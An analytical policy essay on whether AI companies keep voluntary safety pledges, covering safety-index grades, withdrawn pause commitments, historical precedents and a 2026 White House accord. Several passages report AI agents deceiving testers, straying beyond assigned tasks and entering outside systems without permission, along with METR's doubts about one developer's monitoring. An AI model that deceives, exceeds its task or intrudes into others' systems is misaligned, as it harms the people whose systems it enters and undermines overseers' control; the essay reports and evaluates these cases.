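| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F |
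| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The newer edition gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence but a C in its tables. The C is consistent with OpenAI's score, which is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The index's most widely reported finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The wording of the pledges before and after the changes supports the index's finding, though "voided" is too strong for Google, which had left itself an alternative to pausing.

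Yet six of the seven companies graded in both years have higher scores than in July 2025, including all four that weakened their pledges. The institute has since changed some indicators, so small differences mean little. The scores also cover testing, transparency and research, so a company's score can rise even if it gives up a promise. Since the winter 2025 edition, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and only Meta's has risen.

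The index has other weaknesses. It relies mostly on what companies publish and has to take their statements as true, so it does not try to grade how they protect model weights. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A careful company could decline both. Mistral, which finished last, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). That doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

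### The companies' case, and two costly delays

The companies' best argument is that a developer that pauses alone for a year loses customers, researchers and influence over the rules, and may achieve nothing because its competitors build the same model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told TIME that the old policy had fallen behind the technology. The first frameworks set limits for systems that did not yet exist and relied on untried tests, so some mistakes were inevitable. It would be strange to hold a company forever to a threshold that later evidence showed to be badly chosen.

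This is a better reason to correct a threshold than to remove the duty to stop at one. A company could have changed its limits as it learned more and still kept its promise to respect them. The cost argument is stronger, but every developer can make it about every other, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, but only one in which several companies and countries stopped together under terms that outsiders could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company promised to stop first, and that none of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause.

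Companies have nonetheless held back models at some cost, though no published pledge clearly obliged them to. In April 2026, six weeks after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model could find security flaws. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within its assigned tasks.

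The decision meant giving up a finished model, and it is the clearest known case of a company's internal standards stopping a release. OpenAI had other reasons for caution, since its agents had broken into outside organisations that summer and the FTC was investigating. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably delayed its product line by only weeks.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. Smaller experiments continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the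 training delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because one company's pause can do little.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, withdrew the promise in February 2026, and paused in November. As this case shows, a company that drops a pledge will not necessarily behave worse. But under the old policy, outsiders could in principle have said in advance what would make Anthropic stop. Now the company decides when to stop, for how long and what counts as enough improvement, and the public learns of its decisions afterwards.

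### Who checks the replacement

Anthropic has replaced a fixed rule with written judgments, so much depends on their quality. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed one of these judgments in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

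METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These doubts matter for the new policy because a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities becomes weaker with every stronger model. The review also counts in Anthropic's favour, since few other developers have given an outsider access to unflattering material and allowed the criticism to become public.

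Reviewers can criticize a report but have no power to stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems the evaluators find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

The California law that requires safety reports on new models has begun to provide one such tool. It also requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days if they change it materially. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must now explain the change publicly. However, Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as the document that meets the California law, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise to pause,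 as voluntary.

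## What the industry's earlier record says for and against the critics

The companies' retreat from their safety frameworks fits a prediction that critics made on 21 July 2023, the day the White House announced the first AI commitments. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), James Steyer praised the White House but said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". He pointed to social media, where he thought companies had offered "a lot of lip service" and put their profits first.

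Nicole Gill, who runs the campaign group Accountable Tech, went further the same day, calling history "riddled with examples of Big Tech saying one thing and doing another" (*Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023)). She still thought the commitments were important first steps. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) noted that the White House had not explained how it would hold the companies to their word, and asked for enforceable rules. EPIC made no claim about the industry's history.

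Neither Steyer nor Gill named a pledge that a company had broken. Their claim also combines three accusations that need different evidence. Showing that companies break their promises requires comparing a pledge's text with later conduct. Showing that they promise only what they already do requires knowing their earlier plans. Showing that they use promises to put off laws requires some sign that lawmakers held back because of a promise. The first two accusations will rarely both be true of the same pledge, because a company that promises only what it already does will nearly always keep its promise.

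### Do Not Track

The closest precedent for the 2023 commitments is another White House announcement, on online privacy. Online advertisers record which sites people visit and use this to choose which ads to show them. In December 2010 FTC staff proposed a single setting that would let people refuse this tracking. Jon Leibowitz, the agency's chairman, later said the setting had to work on all sites, be easy to use and survive browser updates (Leibowitz (2012), in *Remarks of FTC Chairman Jon Leibowitz at White House Privacy Event*). It also had to limit the data that companies collected, not just the number of targeted ads, and companies that ignored it had to face consequences.

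Do Not Track is a browser setting that sends each website a signal that the user does not want to be tracked. It doesn't block tracking, so it works only if advertisers choose to respect it. On 23 February 2012 they appeared to agree to. The White House's *Plan to Protect Privacy in the Internet Age* lists Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL among the companies that had made the commitment, which together delivered nearly 90% of ads based on browsing habits. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of advertising and media trade associations, described the commitment more narrowly in ANA's *White House, DOC AND FTC Commend DAA’S Self-Regulatory Program* (2012).

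| Who described the promise | What the advertisers would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Use Do Not Track technology in most major browsers, so that people could control tracking | Partly kept: browsers sent the signal, but most sites ignored it |
| FTC chairman | Honour the choices that people made in their browser settings | Broken |
| Digital Advertising Alliance | "Immediately begin work to recognize browser-based choices" | Kept, since it did begin work |

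According to the law firm Wiley's note *White House Announces Consumer Bill of Rights*, the companies gave themselves nine months to carry out their pledge and kept exceptions for market research and product development. A dispute began well before the deadline, in May 2012, when Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. On 9 October the Digital Advertising Alliance replied that it would not penalise members for ignoring that browser's signal (ZwillGen's *Digital Advertising Alliance Rejects Internet Explorer 10 Do Not Track Default Setting* (2012)).

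The advertisers reasonably objected that a default set by Microsoft does not show what the user wants. But the objection did not apply to the many people who had switched the signal on themselves in Firefox or Safari.

Meanwhile the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, was trying to define what a site had to do when it received the signal. In July 2013 its working group rejected the alliance's proposal, which would have limited how long companies kept the addresses of pages a person visited but let them keep recording general interests such as travel. By then the discussions had taken nearly two years, thousands of emails and eight face-to-face meetings, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013).

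The alliance left the group on 17 September 2013. In a letter, its managing director complained that the group still had no agreed definition of "tracking" and accused a co-chairman of abandoning its procedures (Mastria (2013)). He quoted Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate who had also resigned over the lack of clear rules. Other advocates blamed the advertisers. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* argues that the work would have finished a year earlier if Google, Yahoo and the big advertising companies had wanted it to.

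Both accounts can be true, and neither side disputes that Do Not Track failed. All the major browsers offered the signal by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The consortium closed its working group on the signal in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia (2019)). Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in December 2024 because websites largely ignored it, according to BetaNews' *Mozilla removes Do Not Track setting from Firefox and suggests an alternative* (2024). Mozilla recommended a newer signal, Global Privacy Control, which has legal force in some places.

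The White House had called the 2012 promise "FTC-enforceable", but the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over it, probably because of the alliance's wording. An agency would struggle to prove that a group had not "begun work".

The advertisers did keep one older promise. Since 2010 they had been placing on ads a small icon that people could click to refuse targeted advertising. The alliance reported that the icon appeared on more than 900 billion ads a month in early 2012 and more than a trillion by September 2013. It also acknowledged that its 2011 rules, which barred companies from using browsing data to decide on jobs, credit or insurance, "codified existing industry practices".

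### Facebook's promises to its users

Steyer's best evidence was Facebook, though the company had made its promises to users, not to a government. In November 2011 the FTC accused it of deceiving them. Facebook had said they could restrict posts to friends, but their friends' apps could read the posts too. It had said it certified the security of some apps but had not done so. The accusation closest to a broken voluntary commitment was that Facebook had falsely claimed to follow the voluntary Safe Harbor scheme. Facebook settled without admitting to breaking the law. The resulting order, final in August 2012, barred further deception and required outside audits for 20 years.

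Within four months Facebook had removed a notice warning users that their friends' apps could see their information, according to the FTC (2019). In April 2014 it said it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends. It privately gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleges that some were still getting the data in June 2018. Facebook settled these charges in July 2019 for $5 billion, a record for a privacy case. The penalty equaled about 33 days of the company's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion.

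Facebook had set a date for keeping this promise, and by the FTC's account it missed that date by more than three years. But the penalty was for breaking a binding order, so it is odd evidence for a claim about voluntary pledges. The case is also awkward for critics who think binding rules would solve the problem, because Facebook was under a federal order, with auditors, throughout the years in which it allegedly misled its users.

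In August 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled with 29 states over harm to children and teenagers for about $12.2 billion over ten years, again admitting nothing. The sum includes about $459 million for claims arising from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users (Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026)). In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lies about its data practices that it had "systematically broadcast" to the public (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

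The August settlement also brings Meta's public promises closer to legal duties. States can now act on any misleading statement Meta makes about its safety features without proving a separate breach of consumer law, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). Meta's older duties remain in dispute. In 2023 the FTC proposed tightening its order on Meta, and in November 2026 Meta was still arguing that only a federal court had authority over the $5 billion settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

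All this is strong evidence about Meta. Because Meta signed both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord, its history is a good reason to check its promises with particular care. It is a much weaker reason to distrust other companies such as Cohere or IBM.

### The elections accord of 2024

In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 AI companies and social media platforms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord against deceptive AI-made election content. Their eight commitments included labelling AI-made content, looking for it on their platforms, testing their models for the risk, educating voters and being open with the public about this work. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that vague wording had helped to attract such different companies.

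A year later the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group at New York University, assessed what the signatories had reported. Companies could report by answering a letter from Senator Mark Warner, posting to a progress page on the accord's website or responding to a request from the center. About 85% of companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other channels. On average, a report covered two-thirds of the commitments (Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025)).

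In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met. It took the companies' claims on trust, so the ratings depended on how well a company described its work. Google wrote on the accord's website that it supported media literacy but gave no details, and the center rated its commitment to educate the public as partly met. The center rated the same commitment as met based on Google's letter to Warner, in which the company mentioned €25 million for media literacy and information panels about elections.

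The ratings also penalized companies for not reporting. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report. To soften this, the Brennan Center gave each company a composite made up of its best rating on each commitment. In the center's *AI Elections Accord Evaluations* (2025), one signatory that ignored the center's own request got eight "not met" ratings for it, but its composite shows four commitments met, three partly met and one not met.

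Signatories that published nothing broke one of the eight commitments, the promise to inform the public. It is impossible to tell whether companies kept most of the others, because the accord had no agreed measures and gave outsiders no way to check. X, for example, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, which no evidence could disprove.

AI-made disinformation does not seem to have changed the result of any major election in 2024. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, partly credits the AI companies. They may deserve it, but the tools of 2024 were also much weaker, and nobody knows what the same companies would have done without the accord.

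The accord covered only the 2024 elections, yet before the US midterms of November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both set up "war rooms" to catch misuse of their chatbots, Anthropic for the first time (Myers (2026), in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*). Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, found that Anthropic forbids campaigns from making images, video or audio with Claude and that OpenAI takes no political ads, but they did not test whether the rules work. The companies evidently had their own reasons for doing this, which supports the critics' second accusation more than their first.

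### Promises that companies kept

Kept promises are harder to find, partly because few people look for them. One of the better documented is the promise to label AI-generated content. In May 2026 OpenAI agreed to put SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, on all images from its products, and opened a public tool for checking whether an image came from AI (The Indian Express' *OpenAI to step up cyber defenses, anti-misinformation efforts ahead of global elections* (2026)). This partly fulfils a promise OpenAI made at the White House almost three years earlier and repeated at Munich. Anyone can test the tool, so readers don't have to take OpenAI's word for it.

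A company's watermark has limited benefit because it does not cover images made with other companies' tools. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-made political ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. Many carried no label (The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026)).

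Facebook kept its promise on encryption late and only in part. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg promised to build the company's messaging services around end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Messenger began to make it the default for personal chats in December 2023, but Instagram's messages did not get the same default. Security researchers can examine the software, so here too the public does not have to rely only on the company's word.

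Technology companies have a good record of searching for child sexual abuse images, although this is more a practice than a pledge. US law requires online services to report such images when they find them but does not require them to search. The largest platforms search anyway, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives the reports, publishes how many each company sends. Few other voluntary efforts have an outside body keeping count. A rising count is hard to interpret, though, because it could mean more searching or more abuse.

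### Why a list of failures gives no rate

Reporters cover broken promises more often than kept ones because broken promises are news. Suppose companies make 1,000 promises and break 100. If the press covers half of the broken promises and one in fifty of the kept ones, it will publish 50 stories about failures and 18 about successes. A reader relying on those stories would conclude that companies break about three-quarters of their promises, when they actually break a tenth.

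Official records have the same bias. Leibowitz said at the 2012 event that the FTC spent much of its time on companies that had failed to honour their privacy commitments, and that it had pursued dozens. The FTC had no reason to count the companies that had honoured theirs. Nearly every business with a website publishes a privacy policy, so dozens could be a tiny share of the companies that made commitments.

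The record can also understate how often companies break their promises, because some broken promises never come to light. For years, Facebook appeared to have kept the promise it announced in April 2014. Companies also choose what to promise, and many make promises that nobody could catch them breaking.

Working out fairly how often companies keep their promises requires a complete list of promises, drawn up before anyone knows how they turned out. The Seoul commitments and the eight main technology pledges of 2021 are two such lists. Of the 16 Seoul signatories, nine met the deadline, one met it in part and six apparently published nothing. None of the eight 2021 pledges has been proven broken, though three are impossible to check. Steyer said only that "many" companies fail to honour their pledges, and six out of 16 would support that. Gill's "riddled" suggests something closer to a habit,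 which these lists do not show.

### Did the promises delay laws?

The advertisers' promise of 2012 best supports this accusation. The White House announced it while asking Congress to pass a privacy law. The alliance's lawyer, Stu Ingis, said at the time that many members of Congress thought business was "best positioned" to give consumers choices. The consumer group PIRG accused the industry of offering "Do Not Track Sometimes" while lobbying to keep privacy rights weak (*White House Announcing Online Privacy Push*). Congress never passed such a law, even after the promise had visibly collapsed, so the promise was probably not the main obstacle.

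The elections accord did not stop legislation. By July 2026, 31 states had laws on AI-made election content, according to *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (Jenkins, 2026). OpenAI has also endorsed a federal bill that would ban materially deceptive AI-made audio and video of federal candidates (*OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*, Campaigns & Elections, 2026).

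Plenty of evidence shows that people in the industry want to stop some laws, but they do it through political spending. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reportedly spent $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores in a congressional primary. Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety law, which the governor signed in December 2025.

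Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested that the White House turned to voluntary commitments in 2023 because a divided Congress left it few other options (Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023)). She still thought the government should regulate companies instead of compromising with them.

### The defenders' case

Brandie Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest case for the commitments, though she was sceptical at first. On 25 July 2023, Tech Brew quoted her as saying that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Six days later, in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023), she argued that the commitments might be the strongest step available in the United States.

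She expected the promised testing and reporting to produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence against a company that misled the public. This has partly happened. In October 2026 the agency demanded such records from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not appear to have brought a case that rests on a 2023 commitment, and the companies might well have kept the records even if they had made no commitments.

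Nonnecke also thought that voluntary access for auditors and researchers could succeed where a legal mandate might fail. A court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish data about political ads, ruling that it compelled them to speak. A law forcing AI companies to open their models could meet the same objection. Her point about the courts was sound, but voluntary access has been patchy. In the study by Wang and colleagues, half of the 16 signatories scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. California's requirement for safety reports is already in force.

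Her last argument was that secretive competitors would start to share what they knew about risks. This is her best-supported argument, given the Frontier Model Forum and the search that OpenAI's 2026 disclosure prompted at Anthropic.

Nonnecke warned in the same essay that companies had financial reasons to rate their own systems favorably. A year later, she said that they were still "writing the exam by which they are evaluated" (CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation* (2024)).

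Other defenders saw the commitments mainly as a route to law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The executive order that built on the commitments lasted less than 15 months, and the later state and European laws draw more on the companies' safety frameworks.

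Senator Warner, who had spent two years pressing signatories of the elections accord for answers, defended voluntary efforts more modestly. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Warner (2026) called them imperfect and no substitute for a federal law, but also "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media.

Governments could also reward companies that keep their promises by buying from them. California has begun to ask for responsible AI practices from companies that want its contracts (Axios' *AI+ Government*), though this is not tied to the 2023 commitments. In early 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the Defense Department's demand to use the company's AI without restrictions, including for surveillance of Americans (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers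 on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026)). Anthropic stood to lose government business because it had held to limits it set for itself. A federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's ban on the company, and the administration appealed.

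## Applying the test to the 2026 White House accord

It is too early to judge whether the six companies that signed the 2026 accord have kept it, because its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026. That makes it a good test case for the seven steps, since anyone who sets the indicators and the standard of proof now can't adjust them later to suit a company or its critics.

### The text and who wrote it

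The accord fits on one page. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post, counts 308 words. In plain words, and following the text in Tom's Hardware, each company should:

1. run robust controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
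2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed.

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Senior figures from Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Of these four companies, all but AMD had signed the 2023 commitments.

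It is unclear whether the four points are promises. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies pointed out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" implement them. Government lawyers would strike both words from a binding agreement, the official wrote, because nothing could prove them false. The objection is fair to that sentence, but the accord's closing line, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The companies that signed it made a pledge, even if they can still argue about what "this" requires.

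The White House asked companies for the 2021 and 2023 pledges, but the 2026 accord seems to have started with a company. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch, and Huang helped win them over. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

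A company that drafts its own pledge can choose terms it expects to meet. Such terms can still be good, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. But that possibility is a reason to look closely at what the companies were doing before they signed.

### Five questions with dates

The accord had no dates. The deadlines came from the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump set up in October, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December its leaders met the six companies, and the White House published a list of deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) gives the full list. Each deadline can be turned into an indicator.

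| Due | Indicator | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Has the company formed an internal team to monitor model safety? | A charter that names the team's head, powers and reporting line |
| 31 December 2026 | Has it hired an outside auditor? | A statement from the auditor confirming the contract and its scope |
| 31 December 2026 | Has it announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls? | The roadmap, with dates in it |
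| 31 January 2027 | Does it have minimum internal standards for those controls? | The standards, with the date the company adopted them |
| 31 January 2027 | Has an independent board committee met to review compliance? | A dated record of the meeting that names the members |

Five questions about six companies will give 30 results. The public is certain to see only the six results on the roadmap, because "announce" is the only verb in the list that requires a company to publish anything. A company could form a team, hire an auditor and adopt standards without telling the public. Under the rule on silence set out earlier, a company that publishes no roadmap by December 31 has broken that part of its pledge. If it says nothing about its auditor, the verdict is "cannot be told".

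The board review has the weakest wording. According to Reuters (2026), each company "will aim to" have a committee meet by 31 January. If no committee meets, the company can say it aimed to hold the meeting and failed, so this pledge can be rated "kept" but hardly ever "broken". Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded and usually describe their board committees in their spring shareholder statements, so some evidence may appear a few months after the deadline.

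The evaluator also has to decide which text to judge the companies against. The companies signed the accord, but the dates come from the White House's account of a meeting, which it posted on the X account Rapid Response 47. Trump had posted the accord on his own social network. Posts can disappear, so both are worth saving now, along with anything the companies publish about them.

The two texts already differ in ways that matter:

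| Subject | Accord, September | White House statement, December |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls monitor | "Capabilities and alignment" of models | "Alignment" of models |
| Standard for the controls | "Robust" | "Minimum" |
| The outside auditor's job | Assess whether the controls work | "Monitor model safety" |

Monitoring only alignment, or whether models behave as intended, would miss the risk that a criminal could misuse a well-behaved model that is very good at hacking. The accord still stands, so a company should have to meet its September wording as well as the December dates. But a company that met only the December version could claim to have met all five points.

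Meeting all the dates would also not show whether a company had kept the most important promise. The accord's first point is that controls should "ensure" that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did that earlier in the year, the obvious sixth indicator is whether a signatory's model has entered a system without permission since the controls were due. Evidence could come from the victims as well as from the company. One intrusion would show that the company's controls had not ensured what it promised, but it would not prove that the company had no controls, since even good ones can fail.

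### What the text leaves open

The accord requires an independent auditor but does not define one. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor could have helped to design the controls it now reviews, or have other, undisclosed business with the company. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and could gain work from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but her point still holds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

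Scope may matter even more than independence. Suppose two companies each have 40 safety controls. Company A's auditor examines all 40 and finds that 34 work. Company B's auditor examines only the 10 that the company suggested and finds that all of them work. A has to explain six failures, while B can announce a perfect result even though nobody knows whether its other 30 controls work. If the auditors publish only a verdict, customers will probably trust B more, although A has shown that more of its controls work.

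What the auditor examines also matters. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates audits of models from audits of the systems and governance around them. Model audits give the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, but audits of systems and governance cover more and stay useful longer because risks increasingly depend on how a company runs its controls. The accord calls for an audit of systems and governance, since the auditor assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection" operate as intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company's controls work without testing what its models can do.

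The accord does not require anyone to publish the audit or even the auditor's name. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings, so that boards, regulators and customers know how much to rely on them. She also asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a separate check on the quality of the auditors' work. The companies could agree on all of this without a law, because they promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

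The accord also sets no date for finishing an audit. A company that signs a contract on 31 December 2026 and receives its first report in 2029 will have met the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI have been releasing new models every few months, so an audit that takes a year will mostly describe products they no longer sell.

The accord has the least detail on what happens when a company fails. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the internal team and the board committee are to ensure that the company fixes it, but the accord sets no time limit and does not require the company to delay a release in the meantime. It also sets no penalty for a company that ignores it altogether. The former investment official compared this with the agreements that his or her committee negotiates, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. As written, the accord meets none of these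 tests fully, though the outside auditor could make parts of it verifiable.

The task force is the closest thing to a monitor, and it may not last long. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which partly covers the control of models and accountability for them and might lead to firmer rules. The accord names nobody to check on the companies after the 120 days end.

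### Stronger and weaker than the 2023 commitments

In a report carried by Business Standard, the journalist David Sanger (2026) found the accord strikingly similar to the one Biden had reached with many of the same firms three years earlier. Under both, companies set up layers of protection and monitored themselves because regulation could not keep up. The details differ, and neither pledge is stronger in every respect.

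| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Eight promises, with detailed wording on each | Four short points, mostly about who checks the controls |
| Deadlines | None | Five, one of them only an aim |
| Companies | 16 | Six |
| Models | For five promises, only models above a set frontier, mostly on public release | Frontier models in training as well as in use, with no definition of "frontier" |
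| Verification | Outside testing and public reports on models, but no check on the pledge itself | An outside auditor and a board committee, with no duty to publish what they find |
| End | When regulation on the same issues comes into force | None given |

The dates are the clearest improvement. Wang and colleagues had recommended that governments make commitments precise and verifiable, and the December list partly meets the call for precision. Among the Seoul commitments, the one with a date most clearly changed what companies did.

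The accord's other gain is that it covers models from training onwards, not just from release, so it includes internal models such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It does not define "frontier model", which may cause trouble later. OpenAI argued in 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and a signatory could say the same about any product that trails its rivals.

The companies also committed themselves "regardless of whether this is required", so they can't argue, as the 2023 signatories could, that a new law has replaced their pledge.

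The accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments in the subjects it covers. It contains nothing on protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-made images, or studying bias and privacy, and it omits the promise to publish a report with each major release. These gaps matter less for five of the six signatories, which also signed the 2023 commitments and never withdrew from them. xAI did not sign them, though it affirmed the same practices at Seoul.

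Sanger also credits the accord with getting the companies to embed outside experts in their development work with the power to raise the alarm, and he compares these experts to inspectors at nuclear sites. The text does not go that far, since an auditor who visits once, looks at the controls and sends a report to the board would satisfy the third point. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in an essay before the lunch, which may explain Sanger's generous reading, but the page he signed does not include that proposal.

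The accord has the advantage of being public, since outsiders cannot test a pledge they cannot read. By contrast, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank.

### How much of this was already happening

AI Central argues that every signatory already runs all four layers, which would mean the accord prompts almost no new action. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WSVN, said more cautiously that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

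The accord's effect probably varies by company. Anthropic already had a third party check once a year whether it followed its own safety procedures, and had let METR review its risk report. If it names an auditor in December, the accord will deserve little of the credit. By contrast, Meta's latest safety framework gave the board no specific power over deployment, and xAI received an F in the July 2026 safety index. A working board committee at either company would be a real change, and the accord would be a plausible cause.

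Evaluators should therefore record now what each company had in place on 28 September 2026, the day before the signing. They could then check, for each of the 30 results, whether the team, contract or committee already existed. A company that renames an existing team has still kept its promise, unless it claimed to have formed a new one. Either way, evaluators should not credit the accord for that team.

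The accord's most likely side effect is to reduce competition. It includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which the blog AI Central thinks is what makes the accord valuable to the signatories. If Congress copied the four layers, the six companies would comply immediately, while smaller developers and those who give away their models would have to build auditing departments from nothing. AI Central had already accused the leading companies of using safety to shut out rivals, so it was inclined to read the accord this way. But Desai, who favours more auditing, also warns that smaller firms may not be able to afford it. A law could avoid most of the problem by applying only above a certain size or level of capability, as California's law on frontier developers does.

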